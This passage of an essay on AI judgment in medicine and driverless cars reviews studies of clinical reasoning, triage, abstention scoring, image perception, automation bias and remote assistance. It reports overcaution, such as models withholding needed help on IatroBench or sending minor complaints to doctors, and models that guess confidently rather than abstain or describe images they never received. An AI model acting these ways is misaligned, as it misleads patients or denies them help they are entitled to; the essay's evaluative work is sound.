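Medical schools have a test that comes closer to measuring judgment. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes it as a way to assess clinical reasoning in ambiguous situations. A candidate reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, and then learns one more fact. For example, a man is suddenly short of breath and his doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The candidate then learns that one of the man's legs is swollen, and rates whether this makes a clot much less likely (−2), less likely (−1), neither more nor less likely (0), more likely (+1) or much more likely (+2).

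There is no single right answer, so candidates get credit according to how many experts on a panel agree with them. If six of ten experts choose +1, three choose +2 and one chooses 0, a candidate gets a full mark for +1, half a mark for +2 and a sixth of a mark for 0.

McCoy and colleagues (2025) gave language models such a test in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning*, published in NEJM AI. They used 750 questions from 10 international datasets, according to PC Med Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, both well below what these models score on multiple-choice exams. AusDoc's *AI can’t beat doctors at this clinical reasoning test* reports that models often did worse than senior residents, the doctors nearing the end of their specialist training, because the models were overconfident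 and changed their judgments too much in response to one new fact.

The test scores agreement with the expert panel, so a model that interpreted the new fact better than the experts did would lose marks. Experts also rarely choose the extremes of the scale, so a candidate who avoids them will do fairly well even with mediocre reasoning. But overconfidence is a real fault in someone who has to decide when to order another test. Under the threshold approach, a doctor tests only while the probability of disease is in the middle range, so a model that jumps from 40% to 95% because of a swollen leg will skip the scan.

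The models McCoy and colleagues tested are old now, but a 2026 study of 21 models, including GPT-5, supports the same conclusion. In that study, which the hospital group Mass General Brigham announced, Rao and colleagues gave the models facts about a patient in stages. According to 2 Minute Medicine, every model failed more than 80% of the questions that asked for a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The models did much better at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the information. The 80% figure sounds worse than it is because the researchers counted any answer that was not fully correct as a failure, even a list with four of the five expected diseases.

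### Harmful advice on real cases

None of these tests measures how the advice would affect a patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tried to estimate this for 31 models. They took 100 real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altering details to protect the patients. They listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, according to whether its expected benefit outweighed its expected harm and how severe the harm would be. A model made an error of commission if it recommended something harmful, and an error of omission if it left out something the patient needed.

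Over the 100 cases, the best five models made between 11.8 and 14.6 severely harmful errors on average. They included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LiSA 1.0, a medical system that searches reference works before it answers. The worst, o4 mini and GPT-4o mini, made about 40. An imaginary do-nothing adviser that always recommends reassurance and nothing else, included for comparison, made 29. The worst models therefore made more severe errors than the do-nothing adviser, but in fewer cases. The worst model made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, the best in about 9% and the do-nothing adviser in about 29%.

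The study's best-known result is that 76.6% of the severe errors were omissions. Much of that figure reflects how many necessary actions the lists contained, since 63.9% of the severe errors were omissions even when the researchers chose actions at random. In a later version of the study, from 2026, Wu and colleagues also say that their automated grader was very strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A doctor might have inferred the action. Still, the models leave out more than chance would explain, and omissions are hard to catch because an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one.

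In an example from the later version, two models had the same facts and made different decisions. A 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug, with a rash, shaking and unstable blood pressure. She wanted to continue, and the next dose was due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised the doctor to cancel the dose and refer her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a cautious second attempt reasonable, given her wishes and the lack of alternatives, and advised the doctor to warn her of a high risk of a worse reaction. Gemini identified the danger but gave it less weight than the specialists would have, and Wu and colleagues present its response as the weaker one.

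Ten internal medicine physicians answered 30 of the cases without AI. On a safety score that weights errors by severity, the best model scored 9.7 percentage points higher than the physicians, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3 in the medical literature, because it tests recommendations rather than factual knowledge and compares them with doctors' recommendations. But the physicians were generalists answering questions meant for specialists, and no patient received any of the advice.

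### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Among other things, it does triage, telling people how urgently they need care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms and history only and one that added findings such as blood tests. The study ran each version 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

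The headline result was that it undertriaged 52% of emergencies, telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to hospital at once. That is 33 of 64 responses, but all 64 come from just two scenarios. One was a worsening asthma attack. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. Splitting the 33 by scenario gives a less simple picture:

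| Responses that undertriaged | Symptoms only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

With ketoacidosis, more information led to worse decisions. Without test results, ChatGPT Health directed every patient to hospital. When results confirmed the condition, it sometimes treated them as reassuring because they were only mildly abnormal. The same thing happened with asthma, where it described raised carbon dioxide in the blood as "an early sign you’re not ventilating well", then argued that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. Here the system detected the hazard, interpreted it correctly and still chose the wrong action, much as the robotaxi did at the flooded road.

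Irrelevant information also changed its behaviour. When the researchers described a patient with suicidal thoughts and gave no test results, all 16 responses included a crisis-line banner. When they added normal blood test results, which do not measure suicide risk, none of the 16 responses included it.

It did well in other cases. In a supplementary test with stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, none of its 128 responses undertriaged the patient. In cases where two neighbouring levels were both reasonable, 96% of its responses were acceptable. A relative's reassurance changed its recommendation more often in these cases, but most of the new recommendations were still acceptable. It was overcautious with minor complaints. It told 65% of people who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, though it sent none of them to an emergency department.

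The 52% failure rate comes from only two scenarios, so it cannot be applied to emergencies in general. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) repeated the test on six other models with the original prompts and found undertriage in 17% of the emergency responses, all of it in the asthma scenario without test results. The rate also varied greatly with the answer format, while the clinical advice stayed the same. A one-letter answer leaves no room for advice such as "see a doctor tomorrow, but go to hospital now if the inhaler stops helping". The clinician who reviewed the repeat also disagreed that a patient who can speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler must go to the emergency department. Without that disputed vignette, ChatGPT Health undertriaged in 18 of 48 responses, or 38%, which is still high for conditions this dangerous.

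Newer models have not eliminated the problem. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study from November 2026, examined answers to questions about breathing problems. In 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash 8 and Grok 4.1 11. ChatGPT identified every warning sign in 44 responses, Gemini in 39 and Grok in 34. The models that noticed more also made safer recommendations, as we would expect if better perception led to safer decisions, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

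All of these tests give the model a complete and tidy description, which real patients seldom do. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, therefore regards real-world triage as the decisive test. A randomised trial has begun to examine how members of the public describe their symptoms to chatbots and use the answers.

### When it is better not to answer

The usual kind of exam teaches models to make bad decisions about when to decline to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, explains why. Suppose a model thinks its best answer has a probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, then answering earns p points on average. Answering therefore scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even if the answer is almost certainly wrong.

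Now suppose that a wrong answer costs k points. Answering then earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k

which is more than 0 only if p > k / (1 + k). This is the threshold rule for hazards again, with a wrong answer as the needless action. To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner sets k / (1 + k) equal to t, which gives

k = t / (1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75 and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for 0.75, apparently by mistake.) Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the threshold in the instructions of exams already in wide use, so that a model can adapt to it.

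The choice of scoring can reverse a ranking. For example, two models might each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. One guesses and the other abstains. On average, the guesser gets 6 of its 30 guesses right and 24 wrong, so it wins by 76 to 70 under ordinary scoring. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, its score drops to 4, while the other model still has 70.

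Results from an exam that penalises errors look very different from MMLU scores. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, published *AA-Omniscience* in November 2025. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions and subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Only three of the models in the paper scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 on a scale from −100 to 100. Those models have since had several successors, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But they show that models with excellent exam marks could be wrong more often than right on the hard questions they attempted.

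Developers can train this habit away, at least in part. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence p along with each answer. The reward is 1 or 0 for the answer, minus the squared difference between p and that result. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected deduction is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p²

and this is smallest when p equals q, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. The researchers found that training of this kind improved both accuracy and the confidence estimates. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a simple rule on top, which is to abstain whenever p is below t. The model supplies p, but someone still has to choose t, and the right choice depends on what a wrong answer would do to the person asking.

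It also depends on what happens if they get no answer. The derivation gives abstention a score of 0, which assumes that it does no harm. If abstaining loses a points instead, answering is better when p > (k − a) / (1 + k). With a penalty of k = 3, the threshold falls from 75% to 50% as a rises from 0 to 1. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what answers to medical questions leave out, on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about making a risky behaviour less dangerous, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five attempts and Anthropic's Opus averaged 0. A model can therefore look very safe on a test of harmful statements and still do harm by withholding help.

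#### A question the chatbot may not have asked

Besides answering or abstaining, a model can ask for more information, and one case report suggests how much can depend on that. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. He developed hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. For three months he had been using sodium bromide in place of table salt (sodium chloride). Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. He said that he had wanted to cut chloride out of his diet and had consulted ChatGPT.

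His doctors never saw the conversation. Judging by the dates, he had probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both long out of date. When the doctors asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, bromide was among its suggestions. The answer included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. That is some evidence for the man's account, but he may have phrased his question differently or ignored a warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so the suggestion may have correctly answered a question he hadn't meant to ask. A follow-up question about what the bromide was for would probably have prevented the harm.

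### Simple pictures

So far the models' knowledge has been good and the doubt has been about their decisions. With images, their perception is also in doubt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google researchers, collected 544 questions that are easy for people. One is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a pictured table have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four similar versions. The researchers put each question to 18 models several times and calculated how often a model is right on a single try and how often it would be right on all 16 tries if it answered each of the four versions four times.

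| Model | Single try | All 16 tries | All 16, maths and symbol tasks | All 16, vision tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Small differences on a single try become large when a model has to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29 points behind in the second. The second column is more useful for a safety argument because a system that advises thousands of people will be asked every version of a question.

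About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Part of this reflects the mix of questions, 58% of which include an image. But more reasoning apparently does little to help a model that has misread a picture. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score for all 16 tries fell by 42 points on maths and symbol tasks but by only 3 on vision tasks.

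The human testers did best on vision and worst on maths and symbol tasks, of the main categories, and the models did the reverse. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses in the models.

These results don't show that people see better overall, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try, even though the researchers had removed the questions that people found difficult. Nobody measured how often a person would be right 16 times in a row. The results do show that a developer cannot assume superhuman perception, and that premise 2 needs evidence for the particular kind of image a system will process.

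Only 4% of the wrong responses declined to give a definite answer, though this exam, too, gives no credit for abstaining. In 8% of the wrong responses, the model answered a familiar version of the question and overlooked the detail that had changed, which is close to what Bedi and colleagues suspected with MedQA.

#### Answers without the image

A high score on image questions may not show that a model used the image. Wu and colleagues point to earlier studies in which models did well on licensing questions with pictures, and on medical imaging exams, without receiving the pictures. Nori and colleagues (2023) reported this for a text-only version of GPT-4 in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. The wording of a question often reveals the answer. For example, one can guess what a chest X-ray shows if the question describes the patient as a 60-year-old smoker who is coughing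 up blood.

Guessing from context is sometimes reasonable, and doctors do it too, but it becomes dangerous when a model presents the guess as an observation. *MIRAGE* (Asadi et al., 2026) reports that models may confidently describe images that nobody gave them. A patient who forgets to attach a photograph of a mole could get a reassuring description of the mole anyway. Examiners can check for this with fairly little effort by running every image question a second time without the image and counting only how much the score improves when the image is included.

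### Where models decide better than people

The evidence that language models can exercise good judgment is also strong, and much of it is recent. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, published in Science, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 143 difficult cases from a medical journal. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that o1 listed the correct diagnosis among its candidates in 78.3% of the cases and put it first in 52%. It consistently outperformed physicians across the study, including on real cases from an emergency department. These results seem to conflict with the 80% failure rate for differential diagnosis that Rao and colleagues found in newer models. Much of the difference probably comes from the scoring, since Brodeur and colleagues passed any list that contained the right disease, while Rao and colleagues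 failed any list that was incomplete.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) tested a model during real patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, worked with OpenAI to build AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. It showed a green light if it found no problems, yellow for a possible problem and red for one that the clinician had to look at. The study compared 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool.

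This result is much closer to evidence about safety than any exam score. It is still limited to errors in the written records, because patients in the two groups did about equally well afterwards, with no statistically significant difference. Some of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda Health. The tool's value also depended on when it interrupted. A red light on every visit would have caught more mistakes at first, but clinicians would have learned to ignore it. The designers chose the threshold for each colour and the clinicians made the final decisions, so the result reflects their judgment as well as the model's.

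### How much exam scores predict

Knowledge helps, because a model that has no information about bromide poisoning cannot warn anyone about it. Wu and colleagues found that models' safety scores on the 100 cases in their study had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.64 with scores on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two responses.

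Squaring these figures shows that 37% and 41% of the variation in safety goes along with the other score. If a hospital were choosing between two of the tested models picked at random, the one with the higher GPQA-Diamond score would be the safer one about 71% of the time, assuming the scores roughly follow bell curves. That is clearly better than chance, but a poor basis for a decision about patients when the hospital could test safety directly.

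Scores on MedQA, the exam that most resembles clinical work, did not correlate significantly with safety. They correlated only with what the researchers call restraint, the tendency to leave out care of doubtful value. This does not show that medical knowledge is useless, because nearly all the models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly, and the remaining differences are too small and too much a matter of luck to predict differences in safety. MedQA would probably predict safety quite well among weaker models, or between a good model and one with no medical training.

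None of the exams Wu and colleagues studied predicted completeness, the share of cases in which a model recommended every action the patient clearly needed. Newer, larger and more deliberate models were not reliably safer or more complete either. Most of the severe errors were omissions, so completeness is what a hospital would most want to predict. For now, it can do so only by giving the model realistic cases and checking which needed actions it leaves out.

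## Whether a human supervisor supplies the missing judgment

When people doubt a system's judgment, the usual remedy is to leave the decision to a person. The machine provides detections or knowledge, and a radiologist, driver or patient decides what to do. Premise 3 is then unnecessary, because the person's judgment replaces the machine's. Many also hope that the person and the machine will catch each other's mistakes. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes this hope and adds that recent studies give reason to doubt it.

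For the remedy to work, the person has to notice when the machine is wrong, have time to do something about it, keep the skill to do better, and give the machine's output the right weight. A short calculation shows how hard this is. Let e be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and s the share of the machine's right answers that the supervisor spoils. The share of wrong outcomes with a supervisor is

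e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

This is lower than e only if

c / s > (1 − e) / e

If the machine is wrong in 10% of cases, a supervisor improves on it only if they are more than 9 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If it is wrong in 1%, they must be more than 99 times as likely. So the better the machine gets, the harder it is for a supervisor to improve on it. The formula counts all errors equally, though, and a supervisor who spoils a few minor decisions may still be worth having if they prevent a disaster.

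A machine that rarely errs also gives its supervisor little practice at noticing errors. Someone supervising 30,000 miles of driving a year at Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would see one about every 50 years. Unsurprisingly, attention drifts, as it did with Uber's operator in Tempe.

### When the machine's answer is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly,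 and the last column is calculated from those figures.

| Radiologists | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Average over the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have been right on 28 of the 40, or 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. By the formula above, very experienced radiologists would improve on the suggestions only if more than about 28% of the suggestions were wrong, and inexperienced radiologists only if more than about 51% were.

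Radiologists would soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the averages are weak evidence about clinics. The drop after a wrong suggestion also overstates the harm, because it is measured against reading with correct suggestions, which probably helped, rather than reading without suggestions.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include unaided reading. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the mark and in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in both conditions, so the false marks apparently didn't mislead them. Thirty readings per group is a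 small sample, but both experiments suggest that the people who most need the AI's help are the worst at supervising it.

### Combining two opinions about the same X-ray

Even a supervisor who doesn't simply defer to the AI has to decide how much weight to give its output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists read the X-rays alone, with the AI's probabilities of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five specialists as the right answer.

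The AI had only the X-ray, but it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing, and an ideal combination of its prediction with a radiologist's own assessment would have scored 0.88. Seeing the predictions narrowed the gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by about 18%, but did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. The clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%.

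Gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but led those who had confidently ruled out a disease to do worse.

More information should not make a careful reasoner worse on average, so the researchers looked for the mistake. They described each radiologist's final estimate in log odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p):

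final log odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (own log odds)

Someone who correctly combines the AI's prediction with their own reading has b = d = 1 and counts only what the prediction adds to that reading. The researchers estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image.

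For example, suppose 10% of patients have some disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%, and the AI, responding to the same shadow, also gives 30%. If the AI has picked up nothing else, the radiologist should stay at 30%. But 30% is well above the usual 10%, so a radiologist who mistakes the AI's answer for new evidence will count the shadow twice and raise the estimate. With the estimated values of b and d, the final estimate is about 40%.

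Radiologists relied on the AI too much in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment and too little in Agarwal and colleagues'. The settings may explain this, since Dratsch and colleagues built up trust with 10 correct answers and showed a single rating, while Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities. In both experiments, however, the radiologists were poor at judging when to trust the AI. Some were better at it than others, and 48% of Agarwal's radiologists improved with the AI, but experience did not reliably predict who would improve. A 2026 replication study by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, found larger gains among radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own accuracy.

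The AI in this experiment dates from 2019, and a better one would probably be uncertain less often, but the mistake of counting the same evidence twice doesn't depend on the AI's age.

### Loss of skill in colonoscopy

A supervisor also has to remain able to do the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced software for detecting growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed *without* the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, in 1,443 patients. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% after.

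The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network. Exposure to AI still predicted lower detection after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced the software, so other changes between the two periods, such as in doctors' workload or patients' reasons for coming, could have contributed. The researchers stress the limits of an observational study, Scimex reports.

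"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word, since three months is a short time in which to lose a skill that takes years to learn. Romańczyk, who was surprised by the result, suggested to Rogelberg (2025) that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. Doctors used to a machine that points things out may search less actively when it is off, and that habit could be easier to reverse than a lost skill. There is also evidence against deskilling. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a "reassuring signal".

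Even if the software caused the whole drop, a hospital using it might still detect more adenomas overall. In the randomised trial of 685 patients described earlier, software raised adenoma detection by 14.4 points. If both effects applied in the same hospital, total detection would rise as long as doctors used the software in more than about 29% of colonoscopies. The loss matters more for supervision, since a doctor who searches less actively is also less likely to find what the software misses, though Budzyń and colleagues did not measure this directly.

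### Where a conversation loses the knowledge

When a member of the public consults a chatbot, the supervisor is someone with no medical training. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They then named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home. Doctors had decided the right answers in advance.

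The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models. This table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each point, and how often the model alone chose the right action:

| Model | Condition named by the model alone | Condition mentioned in the conversation | Right action, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
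| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In their final answers, participants given a model named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group, most of whom searched the internet or relied on what they knew, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition and did about equally well at choosing the right action.

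The knowledge was lost at two points. The first was when people described the symptoms to the models, which named a relevant condition 18 to 32 percentage points less often in conversation than when given the full scenario. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. A doctor would have asked about other symptoms, because patients often don't know which ones matter.

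At least another 31 points were lost between the models' suggestions and the participants' answers. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Inconsistent advice made choosing harder. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

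A third loss came from the models' own judgment. Given the whole scenario, with no participant involved, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but chose the right action only 56.3% of the time.

Participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might try harder. The researchers collected the data in autumn 2024, and the models they tested are now well out of date. Current models may ask better questions, but only another test with people can show whether this helps ordinary users.

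### Remote assistance for driverless cars

When a driverless car can't proceed or its software is uncertain how to, it sends a request to a remote human assistant, who looks at live video from the car's cameras and answers. The assistant usually cannot steer or brake. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, says its automated system "exclusively determines how to safely execute the suggestion". *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that Tesla is an exception because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles get help.

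In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars (Waymo, 2026). They work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents can move a stopped car, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

#### The wrong answer in Austin

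A remote assistant's wrong answer led to the school bus incident in Austin on January 12, 2026. The NTSB found that the Waymo car had sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and that the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, had replied "No".

A human supervisor is usually meant to supply the judgment, but here the car asked a person to identify something and kept the decision for itself. Its first decision, to stop and ask, was a good one, but the person's perception failed. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether the video was out of date. Neither seems a likely explanation, because the assistant was in Michigan and Waymo puts the typical one-way delay for its US centres at 150 milliseconds, far less time than a bus takes to load children. The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and has not explained the assistant's answer.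 According to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026), the incident has become part of the federal investigation into Waymo's school bus problem.

Markey's office also asks why the car followed the advice. Waymo had told the senator that its cars can reject a suggestion, and the other companies gave similar assurances. But a car that asks for help because it can't identify something is poorly placed to recognise a wrong answer. It could still allow for the chance that the answer is wrong. Suppose the car estimates a 50% chance that the bus's signals are active, and assistants get such questions wrong 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance is still 2%. If passing a loading school bus is 99 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should pass only when the chance is below 1%, so it should keep waiting. A second "No" from another assistant,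 judging the scene independently, would lower the chance to about 0.04%.

#### When there is no time to ask

Remote assistance works only if the car can safely wait for an answer. A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in the five seconds a person might need to read a question and reply. Even a stopped car can be a problem. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer had to move a Waymo car that would not go during the chaos of a shooting in Austin. He scanned a code on the car to reach Waymo's staff, got in after about 30 seconds, and needed nearly another minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car away.

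Many cars may also need help at once. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait until someone answers. Waymo told California's utilities regulator that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. and answers took longer. If 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars sent requests at the same moment, the last would wait about seven minutes, probably in the middle of a junction.

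### Where the combination works

MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, is the best evidence that a person and a machine can do better together, and the German screening study and the Kenyan clinics support the same conclusion. In a smaller study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten radiologists in training read 112 mammography examinations alone and then again with AI. They changed 9.7% of their ratings, and their sensitivity rose from 72.0% to 82.3% without a rise in false alarms. Their ratings were compared with expert opinion rather than confirmed cancers, and some of the improvement may have come from reading the examinations a second time.

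In all of these cases, the person had minutes or longer to decide, was trained to do the job without the machine, and could check the machine's output. A mark on a mammogram directs a radiologist to a particular spot, and a warning about a clinical note directs a clinician to a particular line. Agarwal's radiologists got only a probability, which they had no way to examine. This may be why the marks helped and the probabilities did not, though no study here compared the two directly.

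It also seems sensible for the person to reach a view before seeing the machine's, as happened with the German safety net, the Kenyan tool and the study of trainees. But this order is not enough by itself. Some of Agarwal's radiologists also read each X-ray alone first, and the researchers found no evidence that this affected accuracy.

### Whether removing the person would do better

A hospital might consider letting an AI decide alone if it does better than most radiologists and they do no better with its help. Agarwal and colleagues calculated when that would be worthwhile. When the AI gave a disease a very low probability, it did better alone than radiologists who had its help. When its prediction was uncertain, the radiologists did better than the AI. For clouding of the lung, a common finding, the best policy would involve a radiologist in 51% of cases if missing the disease is considered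 harmful enough. In most of those cases, the radiologist would not see the AI's prediction.

This supports removing the person from some cases, but not all. MASAI similarly divided the work by risk score. Any such division relies on the machine's confidence being accurate. Google's mammography software needed a new threshold in London, so a hospital that had used the old one to decide which images could skip a radiologist would have divided the work wrongly.

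In the chatbot trial, the models alone named a relevant condition nearly three times as often as people who used them. This is weaker evidence for removal than it seems, because the models alone had a complete description written by doctors, while a real patient has to supply the symptoms. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models that played the patient, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, better than the real participants but far below the 94.9% for the models alone. So a good part of the loss comes from having to get the facts through a conversation, even when a model plays the patient.

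The evidence is thinner for driverless cars. Without an assistant, the car in Austin might have waited until the bus left. During the power cut, Waymo's cars handled dark traffic lights without notable problems for the first few hours, and they would have blocked fewer junctions if they hadn't needed confirmation. They might also have caused more crashes, depending on how good their own decisions are at dark junctions, which is the issue in premise 3. Waymo could use its logs to estimate how often assistants correct a car's mistake (c in the formula) and how often they introduce one (s). Without those estimates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the assistants make the cars safer.

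## How to write and test a safety argument that covers judgment

Even if Waymo published how often its remote assistants correct the cars and how often they mislead them, someone would still have to turn those figures into a safety case, an argument that others could check. Fratrik and Nneji (2020), presenting UL 4600, a US standard for driverless vehicles, explain each part of a safety case with a question. The claims answer "What does safe mean?", the arguments answer "Why do we think it's safe?" and the evidence answers "Where's the data?".

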